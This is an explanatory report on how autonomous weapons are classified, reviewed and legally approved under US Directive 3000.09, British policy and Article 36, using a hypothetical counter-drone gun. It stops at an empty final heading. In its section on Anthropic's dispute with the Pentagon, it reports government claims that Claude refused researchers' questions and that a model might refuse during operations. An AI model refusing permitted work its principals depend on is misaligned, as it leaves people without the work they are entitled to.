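# Certifying autonomous weapons: safety cases, rules of engagement, and the gap between tests and combat

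## What it means to certify an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects targets and fires on them without further human action. Some are decades old and contain nothing engineers would now call artificial intelligence. Certifying an autonomous weapon means obtaining the policy, legal, safety and performance approvals that armed forces need before they may use it. Different offices grant these approvals based on different evidence, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom issues a single document that covers them all.

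### Three classes of weapon

The most widely borrowed definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". To engage a target is to use force against it. The 2012 version had "human operator". The current one drops "human" but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

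This definition depends on whether an operator picks the target. The sophistication of the software is irrelevant, and even a purely mechanical device can qualify. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and dives into them without an operator picking the particular radar. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls it arguably autonomous in the directive's sense. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, include a still older weapon, the landmine, though the directive excludes mines.

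A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the munition, as long as the operator chooses the target. With early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles until its operator finds a target, the operator flew the weapon and gave up control only for the final dive. A "specific target group" must be a particular group, such as this flight of enemy aircraft, rather than all enemy aircraft of a given model.

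An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A familiar example is Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that the US Navy has mounted on ships since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. In its automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires by itself while a sailor stands ready to halt it. In much of the public debate, people use other terms for these classes of weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of one that runs unsupervised.

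The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. Anduril, the American manufacturer of the Altius drones, has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. According to Just Security, forces are therefore using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A reviewer has to examine every mode the weapon has, because a later commander could change the current setting.

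All of this wording can still change. A White House memorandum in mid-2026 told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 states meeting under a United Nations weapons convention agreed on basic elements of a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood find that definition too broad because it covers any system capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. That could include a system that only shoots down drones, since the debris can kill people in a town below.

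### A gun over an air base

In a fictional example, a gun protects a military air base against drones. Transport aircraft land on the runway beside it, and rescue helicopters fly low through its field of fire.

The gun has three sensors. A radar measures each object's position and speed. A visible and infrared camera feeds an image classifier trained on pictures of drones and aircraft. A radio interrogator queries the transponders that crewed aircraft use to identify themselves. Software merges the three streams into one track per object and compares each track with a stored description of a drone. Autonomous weapons generally work this way, with sensors that detect heat, movement, shape or speed and software that checks for a match with a target profile people defined beforehand.

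Its rules are short:

- The gun fires only at tracks inside its assigned sector, a wedge of sky 60 degrees wide that reaches 2 kilometres out and 600 metres up.
- It fires only at tracks that the software classifies as drones.
- It never fires on a crewed aircraft, or along a line that passes close to one.
- It fires only while an operator is at the console with a working link, and it stops when the operator orders it to.

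The system is an operator-supervised weapon, and it counts as autonomous because the operator assigns it an area of sky and a class of target rather than a specific target group.

The case for autonomy here is that a person has too little time to decide when many drones arrive together. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and appears on the radar 5 kilometres away reaches the edge of the sector after 60 seconds and the gun 40 seconds later. A person has ample time to look at the radar picture and decide about one such drone. If twenty arrive together, the 40 seconds between the edge of the sector and the gun allow two seconds for each.

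The gun can miss a drone, which may then destroy a parked aircraft or kill people near it. The most serious failure is shooting down a crewed aircraft. Suppose a helicopter returns in heavy rain with a damaged transponder. The radar detects something low and slow, the interrogator gets no reply, and the camera image is blurred. Only the transponder has malfunctioned, but the track fits the profile of a drone. If the gun fires, the directive calls this an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack.

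In its definition of failure, the US Department of Defense describes minimising the risk as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". A gun that avoided unintended engagements by never firing would not meet that standard. Reviewers therefore have to weigh the risk of unintended engagements against the risk of failing to fire when the mission requires it, and they are under pressure to work quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that in November 2026 the US defense secretary reissued a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

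### Four questions and who answers them

A new airliner gets a type certificate when a civil aviation regulator finds that the design meets published airworthiness standards. A weapon has to satisfy different people that policy permits it, that forces can use it lawfully, that it is safe to own and operate, and that it works.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The air-base gun might be lawful but still fire while a mechanic clears a jam. It might be safe for its crew but miss every drone, or hit every drone but belong to a class of weapon that a minister has ruled out. The questions also require different evidence. Lawyers need to know the intended use and expected effects, safety engineers need a hazard analysis, and testers need firing data.

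In the United States, the directive names most of the responsible officials and requires senior policy approvals in addition to all the other reviews. British responsibilities are spread across several documents. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers AI policy, and the ministry's *JSP 815 Element 3* (2024) covers who writes safety policy.

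| Question | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Does policy permit it? | For weapons that need senior approval: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined by the under secretary for research (before development) or for acquisition (before fielding) | The ministry's Director General Delivery and Strategy owns the AI policy; Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee compliance |
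| Can forces use it lawfully? | The military department that acquires the weapon arranges the legal review; the department's General Counsel coordinates on weapons that go to senior approval | Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre |
| Is it safe to own and operate? | The military department that develops it, under Military Standard 882E; the under secretary for research oversees the setting of safety-certification standards | The Director of Defence Safety writes policy; separate defence regulators oversee particular fields |
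| Does it work? | The military department runs the tests; the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges the results for programmes under that office's oversight | The procurement organisation and the commands that will use the weapon, often on ranges that the contractor QinetiQ runs |

The British Ministry of Defence does not publish a list of acceptable systems, because it holds that compliance depends on how a system performs a task rather than on the task itself. It looks for "meaningful human control", exercised through whatever human involvement suits the context. Deciding whether a particular weapon meets that standard takes judgement, and each major organisation in the ministry now has a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal.

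Policy is also the answer most likely to change while the weapon stays the same. The British Ministry of Defence has said publicly that it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that by June British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. American targeting doctrine moved in the same direction in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a revised text that raises the possibility that US forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems, although a Pentagon official maintained that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If one certificate covered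 all four answers, each policy change would reopen questions about fuzes and firing trials that the change does not affect.

### Law, orders and the decision to field

The law of war and rules of engagement (ROE) both govern when the gun may fire. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is the treaty and customary law on conduct in armed conflict. It binds every party to the conflict, and no commander can waive it. ROE are orders from military authorities that state when, where, against whom and how their own forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law of war but cannot permit anything it forbids.

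An enemy attack helicopter with two crew, heading for the runway, is a lawful target under the law of war. The base's rules of engagement (ROE) still forbid the gun to fire on it, because the commander would rather leave crewed aircraft to other weapons than risk a mistake about whose helicopter it is. When a small surveillance drone flies above a crowded market just outside the fence, the ROE may allow the shot, but the law prohibits it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

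Lawyers review a weapon before forces acquire or field it, but the rules of engagement (ROE) come with the operation, and a headquarters can rewrite them overnight. The American directive deals with this by requiring senior reviewers to verify, before fielding, that forces can use the weapon in accordance with ROE "that are applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable". Approval therefore depends partly on predicting ROE that have not yet been written.

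Testing, evaluation and the decision to field are separate steps, though people often confuse them. Suppose testers fly 100 drones into the sector and the gun brings down 93. They then unload the gun and send 40 crewed aircraft past it, and it never attempts to fire. Testing produces these numbers, and evaluation is the judgement of what they show. The gun beat the requirement of 90, but every flight took place in clear weather with working transponders, so the trial doesn't show how the gun would respond to the helicopter in the rain. Fielding is a decision by someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk. Two officials could read the data correctly and still decide differently. One whose base loses aircraft to drones every week might accept the gun, while one whose base has never been attacked might refuse it or restrict it to clear days.

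Under the directive, fielding a weapon means placing it into operational use, as opposed to a test, an exercise or an experiment. A base that installs a prototype to stop real attacks has fielded it, whatever the programme is called.

### The operating envelope and software that changes

Test results hold for the conditions that produced them. The operating envelope is the set of conditions for which officials have approved the weapon, including places, times, targets, weather, interference and anything else that affects its behaviour. For the gun it might include the assigned sector, daylight and darkness, drones above a certain size, rain up to a certain rate, a stated level of radio jamming, and an operator at the console. American policy requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot,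 it must break off or get further input from the operator.

Some limits of the envelope are easier to enforce than others. The gun can measure its bearing and the rainfall, but it has no instrument to detect that a drone is unlike any used in the trials. An enemy has a strong incentive to build such a drone.

An approval also assumes that the software in service is the same software the testers evaluated. "Adaptive" software undermines this assumption in three ways, which call for different treatment.

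Retraining between missions is the easiest case to handle. Engineers train a new version of the classifier on new images of drones, and that version stays fixed while the gun operates, so testers can check each version before it is used. According to the Congressional Research Service, a system must go through testing and evaluation again if machine learning changes its operating state. The American directive also requires testers to confirm that forces can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data, so that they can correct bad behaviour found in the field.

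Accumulated memory is a less conspicuous source of change, because the code and the trained classifier stay the same. Suppose the gun keeps a map of places where its radar has picked up birds, and gives less weight to faint returns from those places. After a month beside a marsh, it will respond to a small drone over that marsh differently from an otherwise identical new gun. Tests of the new gun therefore don't cover the used one, unless the testers also tried a range of stored histories or set a limit on what the memory may change.

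Software that learns in service changes its classification or firing behaviour as it operates, with no pause to test the result. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), which applies to aircraft and related equipment but not to guns, recommends that early users of machine learning keep their trained models fixed and confine them to a defined set of operating conditions. It says that systems that adjust safety-related behaviour from real-time feedback would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them. On a plain reading, that wording could also cover the bird map if the map influences whether the gun fires.

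Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that can alter its own program in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that lawful fielding requires. The Military Aviation Authority, however, contemplates adaptive systems in uncrewed aircraft outside its full certification regime, with compensating measures such as manual overrides, kill switches and a surrounding "safety net" design. They disagree over whether a fixed component can limit a changing one tightly enough that reviewers need to trust only the fixed one. For the air-base gun, the fixed component would be a simple check, separate from the classifier, that blocks the trigger whenever a crewed aircraft might be in the line of fire, but this check would still have to recognise the helicopter with the dead transponder.

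## Working out which approvals a weapon needs

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's most senior officials must review an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, unless it fits one of four exempt kinds of use. A programme office has to establish early whether its weapon is exempt from these reviews.

### The four exemptions

The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, so it applies to a jammer that picks its own targets. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. The air-base gun fires unguided shells, but the directive still covers it because the weapon system under review is the whole assembly of sensors, software and barrel, and the software chooses the target.

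The US Department of Defense requires no senior review for a weapon whose intended use fits one of these descriptions:

- It is semi-autonomous and has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously.
- An operator supervises it, and it engages only materiel (equipment rather than people) to defend a staffed installation, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers.
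- An operator supervises it, and it engages only materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operations.
- It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, and only against materiel.

The gun fits the second description. Its operator can stop it, its targets are drones, people work on the base, and it is there in case many drones arrive together.

This exemption removes only the senior review. The military department must still test the gun, design it to be safe and arrange a legal review. Acquisition rules must also require staff to document why the gun is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. The gun then follows the ordinary purchasing route. Vincent reported that the defense secretary wants to shorten that route for counter-drone weapons.

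Small changes to the gun can alter the answer:

| One change to the gun | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It runs overnight with nobody at the console | Yes | No operator supervises it |
| It goes forward to hunt drones over enemy positions | Yes | It no longer provides local defence |
| It fires at the people launching the drones | Yes | People are not materiel |
| It guards a radar site where nobody works | Yes | The exemption covers only installations with personnel |
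| It rides on a crewed lorry and protects the lorry | No | The exemption extends to vehicles with people aboard |
| It rides on an uncrewed boat on operations and protects the boat | No | The third exemption applies while an operator supervises |
| It jams drones instead of shooting them, with nobody at the console | No | The fourth exemption does not depend on supervision |
| The operator chooses each drone, and the software has no automatic mode | No | The gun is semi-autonomous |

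Movement alone doesn't affect whether a weapon qualifies. Taking part in an attack may not either, since a gun on a crewed vehicle in an advancing column still appears to qualify if it only protects the column from incoming drones.

Of these changes, the loss of the operator is probably the most likely in practice. The gun stops firing when its link to the console fails, so an enemy can disable it by jamming the link. A commander who has lost aircraft that way will want the gun to keep firing without an operator, but a gun set to do so would no longer be exempt. The directive makes combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in this way without specific approval.

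Adding enemy attack helicopters to the target list would make it unclear whether the exemption applies, because a helicopter is equipment but has a crew. The directive takes its definition of materiel from the department's dictionary and has no rule of its own for crewed vehicles, so a careful programme office would get advice before relying on the exemption.

### Two rounds of senior review

If the air force wants the gun to run overnight with nobody at the console, it sends a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, whose Emerging Capabilities Policy Office handles these cases. A working group of lawyers, testers, acquisition staff and Joint Staff officers supports the reviewers and can advise the air force on whether the weapon needs senior review. The 2023 revision created this group. An interviewee told Breaking Defense that before then, it was not clear whom to approach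 or how to start the process.

The first review comes before formal development, which starts at Milestone B (the decision to begin full engineering work) for a major programme and after the preliminary design review for other programmes. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve.

The night version still exists only on paper, so the reviewers examine its design and the plans for testing it. They must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..." and that the design keeps the gun's engagements within the intended time and area. The design and planned use must also account for risks to anything that is not a target, above all the returning helicopter. The reviewers also check the protection against tampering and cyberattack,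 the plans for realistic trials and for following the department's AI ethics principles, and a preliminary legal review.

Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary among the reviewers, who now need results instead of plans. The air force must have shown that its operators, with their actual training and controls, can use the gun within the law of war and the expected rules of engagement. Tests must have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action, and confirmed that engineers can reprogram the gun quickly. The air force also needs a monitoring scheme that detects changes in the gun's surroundings, its incoming data and how forces use it. The lawyers must also have completed their review.

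The requirement for human judgement is difficult to apply to a gun that nobody watches. A person would have to exercise that judgement in advance, by checking that no friendly flights are due and then deciding to switch the gun on for certain hours and a certain sector. The reviewers could accept or reject this, because the directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. The directive also sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements. It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

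Some programme offices might struggle to supply the evidence. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten projects said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The survey suggests that the department cannot take monitoring schemes for granted, but it does not show that any weapon passed senior review without one, because some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

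The directive bans no class of autonomous weapon outright, and without a public record of approvals and refusals, people outside the Defense Department have little way to tell how demanding its reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. Only the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research and the Vice Chairman can request a waiver, so a base commander under attack would have to persuade one of them to do so. The one-sentence waiver provision does not define urgency, set an expiry date or require the review to be held afterwards. A weapon that receives a waiver must still meet the directive's separate requirements for testing, safe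 design and legal review.

### Weapons that are hard to classify

Officials must agree on a weapon's class before they can apply the exemptions. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. A particular formation is a specific target group, so the swarm starts out as a semi-autonomous weapon. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones would have to search the area for individual tanks.

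Once the formation disperses, the swarm no longer seems semi-autonomous, because the drones have to decide which tanks belonged to the formation. Unless they have tracked each tank since the operator's decision, they can't tell the formation's tanks from another unit's tanks of the same model. In effect they are attacking a type of tank rather than a specific target group. The operator did choose those tanks and the search area is limited, but these seem weaker reasons for calling the swarm semi-autonomous. A developer who wants to avoid senior review could make the drones break off when the formation disperses, but many missions would then fail.

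Other weapons could act alone but wait for a person's approval, as Anduril's Altius drones reportedly do. Such a weapon is exempt from review if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The directive requires review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless another exemption covers them. If the software contains an autonomous mode that the services have promised not to use, one official could exempt the weapon because of the promise, while another could require review because the mode exists. Exempting such weapons spares reviewers from examining every weapon with capable software, but reviewing them guards against a later change of setting.

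Classifying a weapon is even harder for outsiders. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described the Libyan government's use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

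A weapon that attacks without a connection to its operator can still be semi-autonomous if the operator chose the target beforehand. When Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, its drones could adjust their flight and identify and prioritise targets after losing radio contact, but according to Just Security operators still selected the final target groups. By the same reasoning, the Kargu-2 was semi-autonomous if an operator in Libya chose the convoy before the link dropped. Mission records or the operators' testimony could establish whether that happened, but wreckage could not.

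Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, think the category is too narrow in practice. In *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that people look for autonomy in the drone or munition and overlook the software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. If one control system decided which of four guns around the base should fire at which drone, each gun would only carry out an assignment, and officials who reviewed the guns separately could miss the software that made the choice. Bondar and Mande would therefore count any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system, whether it runs inside a munition or directs one.

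That proposal follows the wording of the existing definition quite closely. They go further in suggesting that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. An intelligence tool that ranks sites for an analyst could meet that description, and three senior officials could not review every such tool. The boundary will matter more as the Pentagon starts using such software. NDTV reported in June that the department was building a network of AI agents to support targeting.

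### Pressure to rewrite the directive

At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2026, Republican senator Joni Ernst complained that the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had contemplated. Military Times reported that the administration was asking for $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, which had a budget of $225 million that year. Emil Michael, one of the senior reviewers as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, and said he expected the policy to change more often than in the past.

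In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year afterwards. The instruction calls for deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but leaves open whether the exemptions, the two reviews or the waiver should survive.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, but in early December the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to publish a revision, so an unpublished one may exist. Yearly revision would also complicate long programmes, because a weapon that takes five years to develop could pass its first review under one set of rules and reach its second under another.

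Congress may write some of the rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would put the directive's review process into statute, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop it by issuing a new directive. It would also require human supervision, a way to stop an engagement, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a central database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's final passage uncertain. The Senate bill would rely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

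### British and French approaches

JSP 936, the British policy on dependable AI, defines its scope by technology, while the American directive defines its scope by whether a weapon selects targets. An old gun that uses hand-written rules and no machine learning would therefore be an autonomous weapon under the directive but might not count as AI under JSP 936. Without a published list of acceptable systems, a British team could not clear the air-base gun by matching it to a described use, and would have to argue the case for that particular gun, its operator and its controls.

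An American programme office can predict fairly well which approvals it needs, but it has a reason to describe its weapon in whatever terms fit an exemption. A British office has less to gain from doing that, but it is less able to predict what will satisfy its reviewers.

In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised the country to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond the limits their commanders set. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, subject to conditions. Under that definition, the gun that runs overnight with nobody at the console could still be acceptable in France because its rules stay fixed, although it would need senior review in the United States.

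### A supplier's own conditions

Software suppliers can restrict how armed forces use their products, even for uses officials have approved. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Liang. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. After talks failed, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes on 3 March, which allowed the department to exclude its products from defence contracts.

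Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that the company has also argued in court that the government is punishing it for its views, and that the ruling against it exposes other American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Seventeen former senior national security officials supported the company in October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they told the court that the department had announced its decision and supplied the reasons afterwards.

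The Pentagon's case is that Claude might not be available when the military needs it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as complaining that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which are the business of many companies in the department's supply chain. The government also told the court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a potential operation would breach its terms.

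Anthropic fears that a model will attack something it should not, and the department fears that the model will refuse when forces need it. Reviewers of the air-base gun have to weigh the same two risks, but they can compare firing data with a stated requirement, while the company and the department were arguing over who has the authority to decide. Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin said at the May hearing that a private company should not set the rules and that Congress should supply limits.

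The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements and permanently barred the department from enforcing it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The rulings differ partly because the statutes do. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first statute concerns risks from an "adversary", while the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge thought the second statute required it too.

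Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the appeals ruling as too broad. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court ruled it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Many ordinary software suppliers could do the same.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, contractors have to treat the surviving designation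 as binding.

One difficulty for a programme office is that Directive 3000.09 has no "fully autonomous" category. Suppose the supplier of the gun's image classifier forbade its use in fully autonomous weapons. The daytime gun is autonomous under the directive but has an operator who can stop it, so unless the contract defines the term, the supplier and the air force could disagree about whether the ban applies. The overnight version would almost certainly breach the ban, even if all three senior reviewers had approved it. The air force would then need either the supplier's agreement or a different classifier, which would mean repeating many of the tests.

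The June memorandum tries to rule out such situations. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions lasting no more than a year. However, contract terms cannot remove refusals trained into a model, so testers would have to look for them in trials, just as they look for drones the gun fails to engage.

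## Reviewing the weapon under the law of war

The air-base gun is exempt from senior review but still needs legal review. The military lawyer who conducts that review works for the government that wants the weapon, and no outside body checks the result.

### What Article 36 requires

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. Lawyers apply this test to the weapon's normal or expected use, because every rifle would fail a literal reading, since a soldier can aim any rifle at a civilian.

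Acquiring a weapon includes buying it from abroad, so an air force that imports the gun must conduct its own review. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets this body of law, recommends in *New weapons* that exporters check too, though it acknowledges that Article 36 does not specifically require this.

The vast majority of states are party to the protocol, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*. Britain is a party, but the United States and Türkiye are not. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) notes that American forces have nevertheless reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, write that lawyers do not generally regard Article 36 as customary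 law, which would bind states outside the treaty. They argue that other commitments, such as the promise not to use unlawful weapons, still imply a responsibility to assess new ones.

The ICRC's *Review of new weapons* interprets Article 36 as requiring a permanent procedure, mandatory for all arms development and procurement. Far fewer states appear to have one than are bound by the treaty, and the ICRC's *Progress Report Weapons and IHL* (2017) called progress slow. It is hard to count exactly how many do because, as the campaign group Article 36 (2016) explained, states need not publish their reviews and no international body oversees them. States also have no agreed standard for conducting a review, although the ICRC issued a guide in 2006. Two states could therefore review the same gun and reach opposite conclusions without having to explain them.

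Some governments compare how they review autonomous weapons. Australia has convened three expert meetings since 2023. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third, where officials described their countries' methods. Attendance and disclosure were voluntary.

### The reviewer's questions

A reviewer first checks whether any treaty prohibits or restricts the weapon. Treaties cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none singles out autonomous weapons. For the air-base gun, the ammunition needs a closer look than the software at this stage. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, and many small-calibre cannon shells fall below that weight. States have long accepted such shells against aircraft and equipment, so the gun would probably pass, with a note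 that crews should not fire it at people.

The next rule prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning they injure combatants more than any military purpose requires. One example is a weapon that wounds with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Applying this rule to the gun takes little time because its targets have nobody aboard.

The third question is whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. The V-2 rocket of the Second World War is a common example of a weapon that fails this test, because its crews could aim at a city but not at a factory within it. Finally, the reviewer asks whether forces can limit the weapon's effects. A contagious disease would fail because it spreads to civilians wherever the attacker releases it.

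American lawyers ask much the same questions but organize them differently. Under the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, they ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it is in a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, McKee and Colclough explain, the lawyers also examine how forces plan to use it and may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

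For most autonomous weapons, the conditions that reviewers attach to approval probably matter more than the approval itself. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish military from civilian targets limits when, where and how forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. If that is right, few such weapons will fail review outright, and the protection of civilians will depend on the conditions of approval.

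### Judgement that moves into software

The reviewer of an artillery shell mainly needs to know how close it lands to the aim point and how far its fragments travel. The people who fire it are responsible for attacking only military objectives (distinction), weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage (proportionality), and taking feasible steps to spare civilians (precautions). An autonomous weapon's software does some of this work, so the reviewer has to assess that software in advance.

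Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal category, and confirming that the object under attack is the one that fits that category. People can finish all four before firing if an operator picks the target, but if the weapon picks it, they can settle only the legal category, the target profile, and how closely an object must match that profile.

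People decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and load the Harpy drone with a library of radar signals, which it matches against those it detects. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition, leaves more to the machine in one mode, which recognises targets by learned visual features. Those features are only proxies for the facts that make something a lawful target.

The ICRC holds that people must make every legal determination. According to Sari, it considers that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon, and that the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful. Sari objects that there is nothing to verify until a target appears. He adds that the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep checking information during an attack, which only the machine can do after activation. He argues that the ICRC's position, taken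 to its conclusion, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, although the ICRC proposes to ban only some.

Suppose an operator switches on the overnight version of the gun at eight in the evening and goes home. Under the ICRC's approach, the operator must judge at eight whether every shot before dawn would be lawful, which is realistic only for a small sector with little traffic. Sari would let the gun do some of the checking itself during the night, provided people can predict how it will perform and account afterwards for what it did. The two approaches could permit different sectors and hours, but both depend on knowing how often the software makes mistakes.

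An average error rate is a poor guide here. Suppose the gun's software mistakes one crewed aircraft in 1,000 for a drone in ordinary weather and one in 20 in heavy rain, and that 2 per cent of flights pass in heavy rain. Half of all the mistakes then happen in heavy rain, though the overall rate of about one in 500 may look tolerable. A lawyer who sees the results for each environment can forbid automatic fire in heavy rain, which would halve the number of mistakes while affecting only 2 per cent of flights. The lawyer would need new data before approving the gun for a base beside a town, where kites and lit windows appear on camera.

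### Conditions for the air-base gun

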